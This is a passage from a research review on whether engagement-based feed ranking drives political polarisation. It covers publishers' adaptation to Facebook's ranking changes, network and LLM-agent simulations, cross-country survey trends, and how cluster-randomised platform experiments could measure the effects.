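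Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were now the ones that spread, and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to Facebook's new algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works".

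These accounts are unusually direct because they come from people describing their own deliberate strategies, but they also suit those people's interests. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a party that has become more hostile may prefer to blame Facebook. The published documents don't show that anyone checked the Polish figure against the party's posts. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could explain the rise without any change in ranking.

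Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, measured what pages published. They asked 1,115 American users which public pages and groups they followed, then collected the posts that a sample of these published from 2012 to 2023. They used the trend before January 2018 to project what would have happened without the change. The political share of posts was 15.5% above the projection in the first year and 22.1% above it by the fourth, but the number of political posts was close to the projection.

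The political share of posts must have risen because other posts became scarcer. If 18 of every 100 posts were political, the average for the whole period, a 15.5% rise in that share implies about a sixth fewer posts on everything else. Zaman and colleagues attribute this to Facebook filtering non-political posts out of feeds, but they recorded what pages published, not what users saw. A more natural reading is that pages about cooking or pets posted less once fewer people saw them, which is the turnover route. Some sites certainly lost much of their audience. Topix, known for its local forums, lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. The projection cannot separate the effect of the ranking change from those of the 2018 and 2020 elections or the pandemic, and the researchers treat their estimates as better evidence of the effect's direction than of its precise size.

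Ranking can also change what people share by changing who will see it. *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025) uses Facebook's records of news links from 2017 to 2019, grouped by users' political leaning. After Facebook changed its ranking, reshares went much more to people whose politics resembled the sharer's, and Shaw's measure of this tendency rose by 117%. Users who saw a story from their own side also became more likely to reshare it. Shaw suggests that people share partisan news more freely when they expect approval and little criticism. This could happen without anyone's beliefs changing, so it is compatible with the Meta experiment in which removing reshares had no detectable effect on opinions. However, the explanation comes from a model, and the data do not record why people shared stories.

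### Two headlines for one article

Newspapers often give the same article one headline in print and another online, which makes it possible to compare headlines while holding the news constant. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, matched such pairs from 11 large American newspapers between 2017 and 2024 and compared their wording with the language of the two parties in Congress. Online headlines were more slanted and more negative. Most papers leaned further left online than in print, while the *Wall Street Journal* leaned further right.

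On 19 July 2022 Facebook announced that it had reduced political content in feeds, partly by giving less weight to comments and shares on political posts. Online headlines then moved closer in slant to their print versions. This is stronger evidence for an effect of ranking than any of the evidence from 2018, because an offline event should have affected both versions and readers' tastes are unlikely to have changed that week.

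Shen also estimated a model of readers, Facebook and newspapers. In the model, readers preferred some slant, but Facebook's ranking roughly tripled the reward for it, and removing the extra reward would eliminate about 90% of the slant that newspapers added online. The 90% figure depends on assumptions about how editors choose headlines, while the shift after the announcement was observed without them. The timing of that shift is open to question, because Meta had begun testing the policy in the United States in February 2021. If newspapers had already lost reach by July 2022, their editors were probably reacting to the announcement (strategy) rather than to their own numbers (learning).

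The gap in emotional tone did not narrow. Ranking seems to have made headlines more partisan, while their negativity online seems to have come from something else, perhaps the readers. Tone may well matter more than partisanship for affective polarisation.

### Who keeps posting

The same policy had an unintended effect in Italy. Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, examined 2.5 million Facebook posts from 2021 to 2025. Views per post fell 72%, from about 53,000 to 15,000, for members of parliament who held their seats throughout. The decline began about ten months before Meta announced the policy worldwide. After Meta reversed it in January 2025, views recovered to 65% of their earlier level.

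Giglietto also followed 146 pages and public figures classed as extremist, which mostly attacked vaccines, institutions and the mainstream media. They lost only a little reach per post and posted more often, so their total weekly reach grew and they supplied a larger share of political content. Someone looking only at average views per post would miss this and conclude that the policy had worked on everyone. It is not clear whether the policy made them post more, because there is no comparable group of pages that it did not affect.

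Hostile replies may also drive some people away. In the *Spiral of Silence* (2025) model, negative reactions discourage ordinary users from posting. In a version where toxic users enjoy these reactions, the model produces more toxic content. This would make replies a poor signal for ranking, because an angry reply promotes the post and also encourages provocative authors while discouraging milder ones.

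Experiments on political creators have so far shown more about their audiences than about their incentives. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) assigned people creators to follow during the 2024 US elections and rewarded some of them with $20 quizzes. Those participants were about 40 percentage points more likely than the control group to answer questions about the creators' content correctly, so they were paying attention, but the creators' own rewards did not change. *Beyond Likes* (2025) comes closer to testing how incentives affect what people post. It asked participants which of several real Reddit comments they would post and varied the feedback signals attached to them. But a survey choice doesn't put a participant's income, votes or reputation at stake, as posting does for a professional creator.

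### Politics, audiences or ranking

Politicians could have become less civil online because politics became more bitter. But Frimer and colleagues found no increase in incivility offline, either in congressional speeches from 1995 to 2020 or in presidential debates from 1976 to 2016. This is evidence against a general decline in civility, but it isn't decisive, because Congress has rules of decorum and politicians may save their attacks for places without them. Part of the rise on Twitter was due to Donald Trump, as members of Congress became less civil when they wrote to or about him. Incivility among ordinary American users rose by 28%, slightly more than among politicians, which could reflect either the platform or the national mood.

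Politicians also have reasons to adapt that are unrelated to ranking, because winning votes depends on reaching voters and saying what they respond to. Many change what they post on Facebook after their party falls in the polls, according to JOP Blog's *When the Polls Turn Sour* (2025). *Social Media and the Behavior of Politicians*, by Bessone, Campante and colleagues, found that Brazilian legislators increased their online engagement as mobile internet spread, and aimed their posts at particular localities.

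The rival explanations make different predictions about the same authors before and after a change in ranking.

| If the cause is | Posts on the platform that changed | The same authors' posts elsewhere | Reactions per view to hostile posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Shift soon after the change | Little or no shift | Need not change beforehand |
| Offline politics | Shift after political events | Shift at the same time | May rise with events |
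| The audience's tastes | No jump at the change | Shift wherever the audience is similar | Rise before authors adapt |

Reactions per view matter because total likes depend on both how much the audience likes a post and how many people the ranking shows it to. An unannounced change to the ranking would also help distinguish authors who learn from feedback from those who adapt strategically. Authors who learn from feedback should change their posts gradually, with the largest shifts among those whose feedback changed most, whereas a party that reads Meta's announcements can change its posts overnight. Following a fixed set of authors excludes the effect of authors joining and leaving, which can then be measured by adding those authors back in.

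The Italian data come close to allowing this test. They include views and reactions for 281 re-elected members of parliament, and span Meta's introduction and later withdrawal of the policy. If researchers scored the hostility of those members' Facebook posts and their X posts from the same weeks, they could see whether hostility fell after the ranking change in 2021 and rose after its reversal in 2025 on Facebook but not on X.

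## Network structure, and whether polarisation needs a ranking algorithm

What a user sees depends on whom they follow as well as on ranking. People choose which accounts to follow partly by the accounts' politics, and those accounts then influence their own political views. People chose like-minded friends long before feeds existed, so a population might divide without any ranking.

### How ties and opinions shape each other

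Suppose nine of Ana's ten contacts share her view of a new bus lane. She may have sought out people who agree with her, a preference sociologists call homophily. Her contacts may have persuaded her (social influence), or she may have unfollowed those who disagreed. The platform may also have suggested friends of her friends, who tend to resemble her because they know the same people. A snapshot of the network looks the same in all four cases.

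On their own, homophily and unfollowing segregate a network without changing anyone's opinion. Social influence tends to bring people who stay connected into agreement. Together, these processes can leave a population divided, because people come to agree with their remaining contacts and lose touch with those who might have changed their minds.

### A voter model with friend suggestions

Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, combine these processes in an adaptive voter model. Everyone holds one of two opinions, with half the population on each side at first. Each step follows the same rule:

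1. Pick one person at random.
2. With probability p, this person drops one of their links and forms a new one with someone who shares their opinion. In the "global" version, the new contact can be any like-minded person in the network. In the "local" version, it has to be a friend of a friend, as in a platform's friend suggestions. If there is no such person, nothing happens.
3. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p, the person adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen contact.

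The steps repeat until opinions stop changing.

In a small example of the local version, eight people stand in a circle, each linked to the two people beside them. A, B, C and D support the bus lane, while E, F, G and H oppose it. Only the links D–E and H–A connect the two sides.

| Step | What happens | Supporters–opponents | Average share of like-minded contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4–4 | 75% |
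| 1 | D drops E and links to B, a friend of C | 4–4 | 87.5% |
| 2 | H adopts A's opinion | 5–3 | 87.5% |
| 3 | G drops H and links to E, a friend of F | 5–3 | 100% |

The network has now split into a group of five supporters and a group of three opponents, with no link between them. Nobody has a contact who holds the other opinion, so the division is permanent. If G had adopted H's opinion in step 3 instead of dropping the link, support could have spread to F and then E until everyone agreed.

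Veider and colleagues ran the model 500 times for each setting, with 100 people who had four links each on average. When people only copied each other, they reached consensus. Frequent global rewiring produced two groups of almost equal size. Local rewiring broke the network into many small groups and left some people with no contacts. In networks that were tightly clustered from the start, the most common group size was about eight people. One reason for this fragmentation is that friend suggestions can never reconnect two groups that have lost all contact, because nobody in one group has a friend of a friend in the other.

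In this model, a free choice of like-minded contacts is enough to divide a population into two camps. Friend suggestions mainly change the form of the division, and two large camps look more like party politics than a dozen small groups do. Veider and colleagues nevertheless count the local version as more polarised, because it leaves the two opinions more evenly balanced across the population. (Their conclusion says that local rewiring makes the balance more lopsided, but their results show the reverse.)

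The model assumes that people who change contacts always choose someone who agrees with them. When one new link in ten went to the other side instead, local rewiring left mostly isolated people, so the details of the outcome are sensitive to this assumption. Real suggestions may also be less one-sided than the model's. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) cites an audit of Twitter's "Who To Follow" feature, which found that it produced networks that were denser but less politically uniform than those built through social endorsement. By contrast, *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) cites a model in which suggesting very similar people to each other makes polarisation worse. The effect of a platform's suggestions therefore depends on how similar the suggested people are, which researchers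 can measure.

### Which comes first

Segregation and polarisation need not develop at the same time. In the model by Zhao and colleagues, 500 users hold opinions between −1 and 1 and see both recommended posts and posts from accounts they follow. They ignore any post 0.45 or more away from their own opinion and move a little towards the average of the rest. A user at 0.2 who sees posts at 0.5, 0.6 and −0.4 moves towards the first two and ignores the third. Users also sometimes unfollow an author they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post they agree with.

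One study compared recommendations based on similar opinions with recommendations based on shared contacts. When opinions and follows changed at comparable speeds, opinion-based recommendations tended to segregate the network before opinions split. With recommendations based on shared contacts, opinions more often split first. But both orders also occurred with random recommendations, depending on how quickly users changed their minds.

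Reposting had more influence on how the simulations ended. Without it, networks that segregated first almost always reached consensus eventually, but when reposting was allowed, a substantial proportion ended up polarised. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to reposts creating many small pockets of opinion, where people who are slow to change their minds get stuck.

If segregation comes first, an experiment that surveys people's attitudes after a few weeks could find no effect even though their networks are already dividing. The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues would fit this pattern, since newcomers to the ranked feed changed whom they followed but not how they felt about the parties. The result would fit equally well if those feelings never change.

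### Recommendations among language-model agents

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* uses language models instead of a formula to update agents' opinions. In the main experiment, 100 agents discuss remote work. An agent that receives a post is told its own current position and how stubborn it is, and then chooses a new position between −1 and 1. The study tests two kinds of recommendation. One adds 200 permanent links to the network at the start, and the other shows every post to four extra agents.

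Without recommendations, the variance of opinions ended at 0.64, where 1 would mean two equal camps at opposite extremes. Recommendations raised it by between 0.05 and 0.12. Part of this increase came from agents seeing more posts; with the number of posts held equal, it was 0.04 to 0.08. Some of that could be chance, because each condition had only ten runs and their results varied widely.

Moderate opinions became rarer even without recommendations. The researchers suggest that contact between neighbours may be enough to cause polarisation, but the language models may also be responsible. In separate tests, agents that read a more moderate post from their own side became more extreme about a fifth of the time. After reading a post from the other side, they moved further away from it in 27–40% of cases, depending on the model. If people move away from what they read less often than these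 agents did, the same network might not polarise.

### Six remedies on a minimal platform

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) report the best-known simulation used to argue that ranking is not the root of the problem in *Can We Fix Social Media?*. They gave 500 language-model agents the characteristics of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, such as age, religion and party. The agents could write posts about news headlines, repost what they saw and follow each other.

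After 10,000 steps, the network had three familiar problems. About 92% of follows were between agents on the same political side. A tenth of agents had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90% of reposts. Agents who were more partisan had slightly more followers, although the correlation averaged only 0.11 across the five runs and was almost zero in one of them.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies in deliberately extreme forms, to find the most that each could achieve.

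| Remedy | Segregation | Concentration of influence | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in chronological order | Not reduced | Much lower | Larger |
| Show fewer heavily reposted posts | No change | Lower | No change |
| Show more posts from the other side | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Favour empathetic and well-reasoned posts | Slightly lower | Slightly higher | Much smaller |
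| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Favouring empathetic posts reduced segregation more than any other remedy, but it lowered the share of follows within the same side only from 92% to 87%. Larooij and Törnberg trace the problems to reposting. People repost what provokes a partisan reaction, which introduces their followers to new accounts, and the followers' choices determine what they see next. If this is right, adjusting the ranking leaves the main cause in place.

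They describe these problems as arising without recommendation algorithms, but their basic platform had a simple one, which filled half of each timeline with popular posts by strangers. Their chronological version came closest to a platform without ranking, and its results differed across the three problems. Segregation was no lower, so it did not require ranking in this simulation. Concentration fell sharply, and the most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203, so ranking had caused much of it. The advantage of partisan users grew, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more when nothing filtered the other posts.

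Ranking also had a clear effect in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a simulation with 13,835 agents. Moving verified news to prominent positions in the feed increased engagement with news more than adding news or celebrity endorsements did. The outcome was engagement with news, not polarisation, but the result is still a reason not to generalise from the failure of six particular remedies.

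Larooij and Törnberg measured who followed whom, so their results concern segregation and influence and do not show that agents came to dislike the other party. The agents' choices may also reflect a language model's stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, although two other models produced similar patterns. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point.

### Partisan sorting

Törnberg argues in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) that social media could also polarise people by connecting them over long distances, whatever the order of their feeds. When people talk mainly to their neighbours, local loyalties cut across party lines. *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (University of Amsterdam, 2022) gives the example of Republicans in Mississippi, who may share more with the Democrats next door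 than with Republicans in Texas. If they mostly talk to Republicans all over the country instead, their other loyalties start to line up with their party.

Suppose a country has a farming region, where nearly everyone wants water subsidies, and a mining region, where nearly everyone opposes them. Each party has supporters in both regions, so a dispute about water divides both parties. If people start to adopt their party's view on the subsidies, the same dispute sets one party against the other. The number of people on each side may be unchanged, but there are now fewer issues on which supporters of different parties agree. This is a broader version of the sorting described earlier, in which people's party came to match their view on a single issue.

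Törnberg rejects the echo chamber as an explanation for polarisation and compares the internet to the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where separate groups form and come into conflict. On this account, contact with opponents can increase polarisation, and a chronological feed full of national politics would still sort people. The evidence for this mechanism is a simulation, which Törnberg describes as an attempt to capture a mechanism in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*.

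Survey data support the importance of sorting by political attitudes, but not by demographic group. *The Rise of Affective Polarization* examines American surveys from 1952 to 2020 and finds that the alignment of party with political attitudes could explain 53–63% of the rise in affective polarisation since 1980, while the alignment of party with demographic groups could explain at most 2.5%. Attitudes have been aligning with party since 1972, more than thirty years before social media could have contributed.

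### The size of like-minded groups

Another argument concerns false beliefs. Farrell and Shalizi (2024), in *Bias, Skew, and Search Engines Are Sufficient to Explain Online Toxicity*, imagine an internet that never adopted engagement-based ranking and still worked roughly as it did in 2012. They assume that people mostly look for justifications of what they already want to believe. Each day, one dissatisfied person goes online to look for such a justification. With probability ρ (rho), they join an existing group, chosen with probability proportional to its size. Otherwise, they start a new group.

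If there are groups of six, three and one, someone who joins a group has a 60% chance of choosing the largest, which then becomes easier still to find. In the long run, the proportion of groups with k members is approximately proportional to

k^(−1 − 1/ρ)

for large k. A few groups become huge while most stay tiny. When ρ is 2/3, about 42 groups in a million have 1,000 members or more. When ρ is 0.9, about 490 do. Farrell and Shalizi argue that search engines raised ρ by helping people find others who shared their dissatisfaction, wherever they lived. Before the web, such people were scattered among separate communities, and no group could outgrow its own community.

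The argument explains how large groups with shared false beliefs could form without personalised feeds. It still involves ranking, because the search engines in the model put popular pages first. It does not address how far apart the groups' beliefs are or how much their members dislike each other. Farrell and Shalizi state that it does not show that social media algorithms are irrelevant. In *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy*, Farrell (2024) replies to a critic that the algorithms may have contributed to the problems, but that the problems would probably exist without them.

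### Possible causes and actual causes

Polarisation arises in these models without a ranking algorithm, so it doesn't require one. Ranking could still make a large difference, though some commentators conclude from the models that it makes little. An invented example gives the share of follows that connect people on the same political side on four versions of a platform.

| | People choose accounts at random | People prefer their own side |
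|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 50% | 80% |
| Ranking | 75% | 90% |

People's preferences can segregate this platform even without ranking, raising the share from 50% to 80%. Ranking adds another 10 percentage points when people have those preferences. If the bottom-right figure were 80%, ranking would add nothing there, even though it would still raise segregation among people who chose at random. A model containing only the top row would give the same results in both cases.

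Conversely, the fact that ranking can segregate the platform by itself, raising the share from 50% to 75%, does not make it the main cause where people also prefer their own side. The same caution applies to the feedback model by Germano and colleagues, in which rewarding sharing makes the two sides' reading diverge. To learn what ranking contributes, researchers have to compare the two cells in the right-hand column, using preferences measured in real people.

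### Older Americans and other countries

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, combined eight measures of polarisation in the United States into an index. It rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18–39 between 1996 and 2016 (dates from Brown University, 2017). Yet the young were much more likely to use social media. In 2012, about 80% of them did, compared with fewer than 20% of the old (Klein, 2017). This is evidence against social media being the main cause of polarisation, because its heaviest users should then have polarised most.

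Spillovers could explain part of this, because younger users might influence older relatives or push politicians and television channels to take harder positions. But spillovers that affect everyone equally cannot reverse the order of the age groups. Suppose using social media widens a person's affective gap by 10 points, and 80% of the young and 20% of the old use it. The direct effect raises the average gap by 8 points among the young and 2 among the old. If spillovers add another 5 points for everyone, the totals are 13 and 7. For the old to polarise more, they would have to react more strongly than the young, or something else must have affected them.

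In a summary of the research for the Cato Institute, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro conclude that such differences and spillovers would have to be quite large for the internet to be the main driver of polarisation. Shapiro says in Kiley (2017), *Political polarization?*, that the findings do not rule out some role for the internet. The findings are less informative about today's ranking algorithms because the data end in the year Twitter introduced its ranked feed.

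*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), by the same three economists, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, uses 149 surveys from twelve wealthy democracies over about four decades. Affective polarisation rose fastest in the United States, by 5.6 points a decade. It rose more slowly in five other countries and fell in six, including Britain, Sweden and Germany. This looks like strong evidence against any cause that all twelve share, such as the internet. In a 2020 draft covering nine countries, the economists accordingly favoured causes more specific to the United States, such as growing racial divisions and partisan cable news.

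The picture changes when the period is divided at 2000. The table gives the trends for six of the countries in points per decade.

| | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Canada | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| Sweden | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Australia | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Germany | −4.6 | −2.4 |
| Switzerland | +6.8 | +0.4 |

In eleven of the twelve countries, all except Switzerland, the trend in polarisation was more upward after 2000 than before. The change was statistically significant only in the United States and Sweden, and some estimates rest on three surveys. Even so, the pattern is consistent with a shared cause that pushed polarisation up in countries whose earlier trends differed. It does not identify that cause, and 2000 is several years too early for social media.

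Polarisation among politicians, not internet use, is the best predictor of the differences between countries. Its rank correlation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011), whereas growth in online news had no such positive association. Boxell and colleagues consider firm conclusions difficult with only twelve countries, and politicians may be responding to voters as well as leading them. Many divisions are also far older than the internet. *The evolving study of political polarization* traces European party conflict to long-standing divisions between classes, between town and country, and between church and state.

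Studies designed to identify causes are less favourable to the internet than these comparisons. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that both social media and internet use increased political polarisation in established democracies, although some experiments found the opposite. These results measure the effect of going online at all, so the increase could come from long-distance contact as much as from ranking.

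Offline causes and ranking may also reinforce each other. Politicians who attack their opponents supply hostile posts that an engagement-based feed can promote. The same algorithm could then increase polarisation more in a country with bitterly divided parties than in one without them, and researchers comparing the two countries would attribute the whole difference to their politicians.

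## Evidence that could test a mechanism at the scale of a platform

Researchers can get closer to measuring a platform-wide effect by changing the feeds of whole groups of connected people. Experiments on scattered users miss most of the effects that users have on one another, and comparisons between countries mix the effects of ranking with those of everything else that differs between the countries.

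### Assigning communities instead of individuals

Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups of connected people, rather than individuals, to a treatment. Someone testing a teaching method, for instance, may assign schools and then measure pupils. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) gives two common reasons for this: it may be impractical to treat members of the same group differently, and one person's treatment may change another's outcome (interference). The second reason applies to feeds. If a whole community gets a new ranking, each member's hostility reflects their friends' new feeds as well as their own, as it would if the whole platform got the ranking.

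Social networks don't come divided into communities the way pupils are divided into schools, so a platform has to find them. At Facebook, Karrer and colleagues ran clustering software on a network with about 2 billion members and 90 billion ties. A single cluster containing everyone would keep every tie inside it but leave no other group to compare it with, while clusters of one person would be an ordinary experiment that assigns people individually. Between these extremes, clusters of very unequal size kept many more ties inside them than equal-sized clusters did, and gave similarly precise estimates.

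By default, Facebook's system runs an ordinary experiment alongside each clustered one, because a difference between the two estimates reveals interference. Clustered experiments can also reveal changes in supply. When Facebook moved neglected job adverts up the list in whole commuting areas, employers there became 17% more likely to post another job (95% confidence interval 1% to 33%). To test whether ranking changes what politicians post, researchers would look for the same kind of response.

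LinkedIn has developed similar methods, according to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026). Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the academic studies with Meta nevertheless assigned treatments to individuals.

### The cost in statistical power

Clustering makes an experiment less precise, because members of a community resemble one another and each extra member adds less information than a stranger would. Suppose an experiment covers 1,000 communities of 500 people and gives half the communities a new ranking. Suppose also that 2% of the variation in affective polarisation lies between communities, which is a within-community correlation of 0.02. The design effect is the factor by which clustering shrinks the sample:

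design effect = 1 + (community size − 1) × correlation = 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98

The 500,000 participants therefore count as about 45,500. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest detectable effect, in standard deviations, is about

5.6 / √(number that the participants count as)

| Design | Participants | Count as | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
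| Individuals | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 communities of 500 | 500,000 | 45,500 | 0.026 |
| 100 communities of 500 | 50,000 | 4,550 | 0.083 |
| 100 communities of 5,000 | 500,000 | 4,950 | 0.080 |

The last two rows show that making communities ten times larger hardly helps. Researchers need more communities.

Stray and colleagues found that changing individual feeds reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. If the platform-wide effect were the same size, 1,000 communities would be barely enough to detect it. With the positive spillover from the earlier invented example, the effect would be 0.068 standard deviations, and about 150 communities would be enough. A clustered experiment is less sensitive than an individually randomised one with the same number of participants, but the effect it measures may be larger.

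The correlation of 0.02 is an assumption. The real figure could be higher because friends often share political views. At 0.05, the smallest detectable effect with 1,000 communities would be 0.040. Researchers can detect smaller effects if they measure the outcome before the experiment and adjust for existing differences. Karrer and colleagues report that such adjustment can cut standard errors by over 30% in experiments on commuting areas.

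### Ties between communities

Online communities always have ties to people outside them. In Facebook's test of a new design for replying to Stories, only about 40% of ties were between people in the same cluster.

The earlier invented example, with a direct effect of 0.03 standard deviations, a spillover of 0.6 and a platform-wide effect of 0.075, shows how much this matters. Suppose half the communities have the new ranking system. A person's contacts outside their own community are then an even mix of treated and untreated people, whichever group the person is in. Those contacts shift both groups equally, so their influence cancels out of the comparison. The experiment measures

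direct effect / (1 − spillover × share of contacts inside the community)

| Share of contacts inside the community | Effect the experiment measures |
|---|---|
| 0% (same as assigning individuals) | 0.030 |
| 40% | 0.039 |
| 80% | 0.058 |
| 100% | 0.075 |

When 40% of people's contacts are inside their own community, the experiment captures only about a fifth of the spillover. Even with 1,000 communities, it could not reliably distinguish 0.039 from 0.030.

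An experiment that assigns groups of friends to the same ranking system can test whether hostility spreads between friends, but not whether ranking changes what national politicians write, because treated and untreated groups read the same politicians. To test that, researchers could instead assign ranking systems by region and study local politicians, whose followers mostly live nearby.

The treated and untreated clusters may also contain different kinds of people. *Estimating Causal Effects in Networks with Cluster-Based Bandits* (2025) describes a remedy from Fatemi and Zheleva, who pair similar clusters and randomly treat one cluster in each pair.

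### Reddit communities and Mexican municipalities

Researchers have also run experiments on whole groups without a platform's help. For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) created six private Reddit communities and randomly assigned 520 Americans to them. Members discussed 20 political issues over four weeks in the summer of 2024. In two communities they could earn $2 for each day they commented, in two others they received reminders to stay civil, and the remaining two were controls.

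Neither treatment had a detectable effect on affective polarisation, but only a very large effect would have been detectable. With a within-community correlation of 0.02, the roughly 350 people in one treatment and the control communities combined provide as much information as about 130 independent participants, so the smallest detectable effect is about half a standard deviation. Surveying people both before and after the discussions makes somewhat smaller effects detectable. Oswald and colleagues also found that communities that seemed similar could quickly diverge, which is a serious problem with only two communities per condition.

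The experiment was more informative about who posts. People who saw the discussions as toxic were less likely to comment, but among those who commented, the ones who perceived more toxicity wrote more. People also commented more after their earlier comments received upvotes. Both patterns fit the idea that turnover and learning shape the supply of posts, although the researchers did not randomise votes or perceptions.

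Municipalities are more promising units, because there are many of them and neighbours talk to each other. In *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues studied a Facebook ad campaign before Mexico's 2018 municipal elections. The ads were 26-second videos showing how much irregular spending federal auditors had found in the viewer's municipality. The researchers randomly assigned 128 municipalities to have ads targeted at none, 20% or 80% of the electorate, and then randomly chose which areas of the targeted municipalities would get them.

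Where auditors had found little or no irregular spending, the ads raised the governing party's share of the vote. Its share in targeted areas rose by 2–3 percentage points when the campaign covered 20% of the electorate and by 7–8 points when it covered 80%. People in targeted areas saw and engaged with the ads about equally at both levels of coverage, so the extra effect probably came from more of their neighbours being targeted too. At 80% coverage, areas without ads shifted almost as much as areas with them. The effects were larger where residents were more likely to be Facebook friends. The researchers found no sign that politicians or news outlets had reacted.

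An experiment at 20% coverage would have understated the effect of a near-universal campaign by a factor of about three. This result concerns votes and information about public spending, not hostility, but a platform could test a feed in the same way by giving a new ranking to 0%, 20% or 80% of users in different municipalities. If hostility spreads between people, the effect on each user should grow with the share of users who get the new ranking.

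Such an experiment could be a feasible size. *All Eyes on Them*, which has a sample of 698 municipalities, reports on a Facebook campaign in Colombia that reached more than 4.4 million people. If researchers changed feeds in half of that number of municipalities and surveyed only 50 people in each of the 698, they could detect an effect of about 0.042 standard deviations, again assuming a correlation of 0.02. Surveying 500 people in each would lower the detectable effect only to 0.031.

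### Launches, outages and bans

Some events change a whole network without an experiment. Their effects include spillovers and changes in what people post, but researchers have to find a suitable comparison to measure them.

Researchers can use a staggered launch to estimate a platform's effects. Facebook opened to American colleges at different times, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research that used this to estimate its effect on students' mental health. The method assumes that, without Facebook, students at the early and later colleges would have changed in the same way. The estimate can be wrong if Facebook chose the early colleges for reasons related to the outcome, or if students at the later colleges already felt the effects through friends elsewhere. If a company introduced a new ranking country by country, researchers could study it in the same way, provided that the order did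 not follow political events.

Outages usually have technical causes, so they are less likely to coincide with political events. Researchers still have to assume that nothing else changed at the same time and that users did not move to another app. Because most outages last only hours, researchers can use them to study what people do without a feed, but can learn little about slow changes in how people feel about a party.

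A ban can last for weeks, but it usually follows a political conflict that may itself affect the outcome. Brazil's ban on X, which began at the end of August 2024, is a recent example. *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, which Tiago Ventura presented in a talk hosted by Western University (2026), uses an event study to compare the same users before, during and after the ban. It estimates users' politics from the news sites they linked to in the three months before the ban.

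According to reading notes on *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, 2,346 of the 7,291 users who had been active before the ban went silent during it, and 656 never returned. Left-leaning users were more likely to leave. Right-leaning users' share of likes rose from about 73% to about 90% during the ban, then settled at around 80%. CSMaP quotes the researchers as calling this a "sorting ratchet". People whose political allies have left a platform find less to read there, so they have less reason to come back.

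This looks like hysteresis on a real platform, because restoring access did not restore the earlier mix of users. But the two sides had begun to diverge in mid-August, before the ban took effect, as the legal conflict over X escalated, so some left-leaning users may have left because of the conflict rather than the ban. The ban was also incomplete. X still averaged 82,000 active users a day during it, according to FGV Comunicação Rio's *Após queda no volume de postagens*. The results also concern only who uses X, not how Brazilians feel about their opponents. Like deactivation, a ban removes much more than ranking, so no study of a ban could isolate the effect of ranking.

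### When a simulation counts as evidence

Nobody can run a ten-year experiment on a country, so claims about long-term effects will always depend partly on models. Many models can produce polarisation, so the fact that one does is weak evidence that it is correct. A model is more convincing if its inputs come from measurements, if it reproduces patterns that were not used to build it, and if plausible rival models fail to reproduce them.

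Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain that researchers can add the reductions in sharing measured in experiments to a contagion model, in which misinformation spreads from person to person like a disease, and then estimate how far misinformation would have spread with an intervention in place. The prediction that Community Notes, the volunteer corrections on X, would do little to limit misinformation came from a contagion model.

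Simple arithmetic shows why a strong individual effect can have a weak collective one. Suppose a note halves any further spread of a post, but only a quarter of misleading posts receive one, and by then they have already had 80% of their views. If all the posts are equally popular, notes reduce total views by

0.25 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 2.5%

The contagion model's inputs came from data, and its prediction did not depend on the later observations that confirmed it. It also did better than the simplest alternative, which assumes that the experimental effect applies to every view. But any model in which notes arrived late would have predicted a small effect, so the result is good evidence about timing and coverage but little evidence about how misinformation passes from person to person. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) note in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating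 exposure from engagement* that the model included neither a social network nor a ranking system.

### Separating exposure from engagement

Pisani and colleagues built a model that includes both. It separates what users see from how they respond:

expected retweets = posts viewed × share from a given account × chance of retweeting each one

A user who views 200 posts in a month, 10% of them from one newspaper, and retweets a fifth of those makes 4 retweets of that newspaper. The model estimates all three quantities, mainly from the previous month's retweets. It assumes that people who retweeted more also view more. The share of viewed posts that comes from each account depends on what similar users retweeted and how often the account posts. The chance of a retweet depends on how much of the account's output the user retweeted before.

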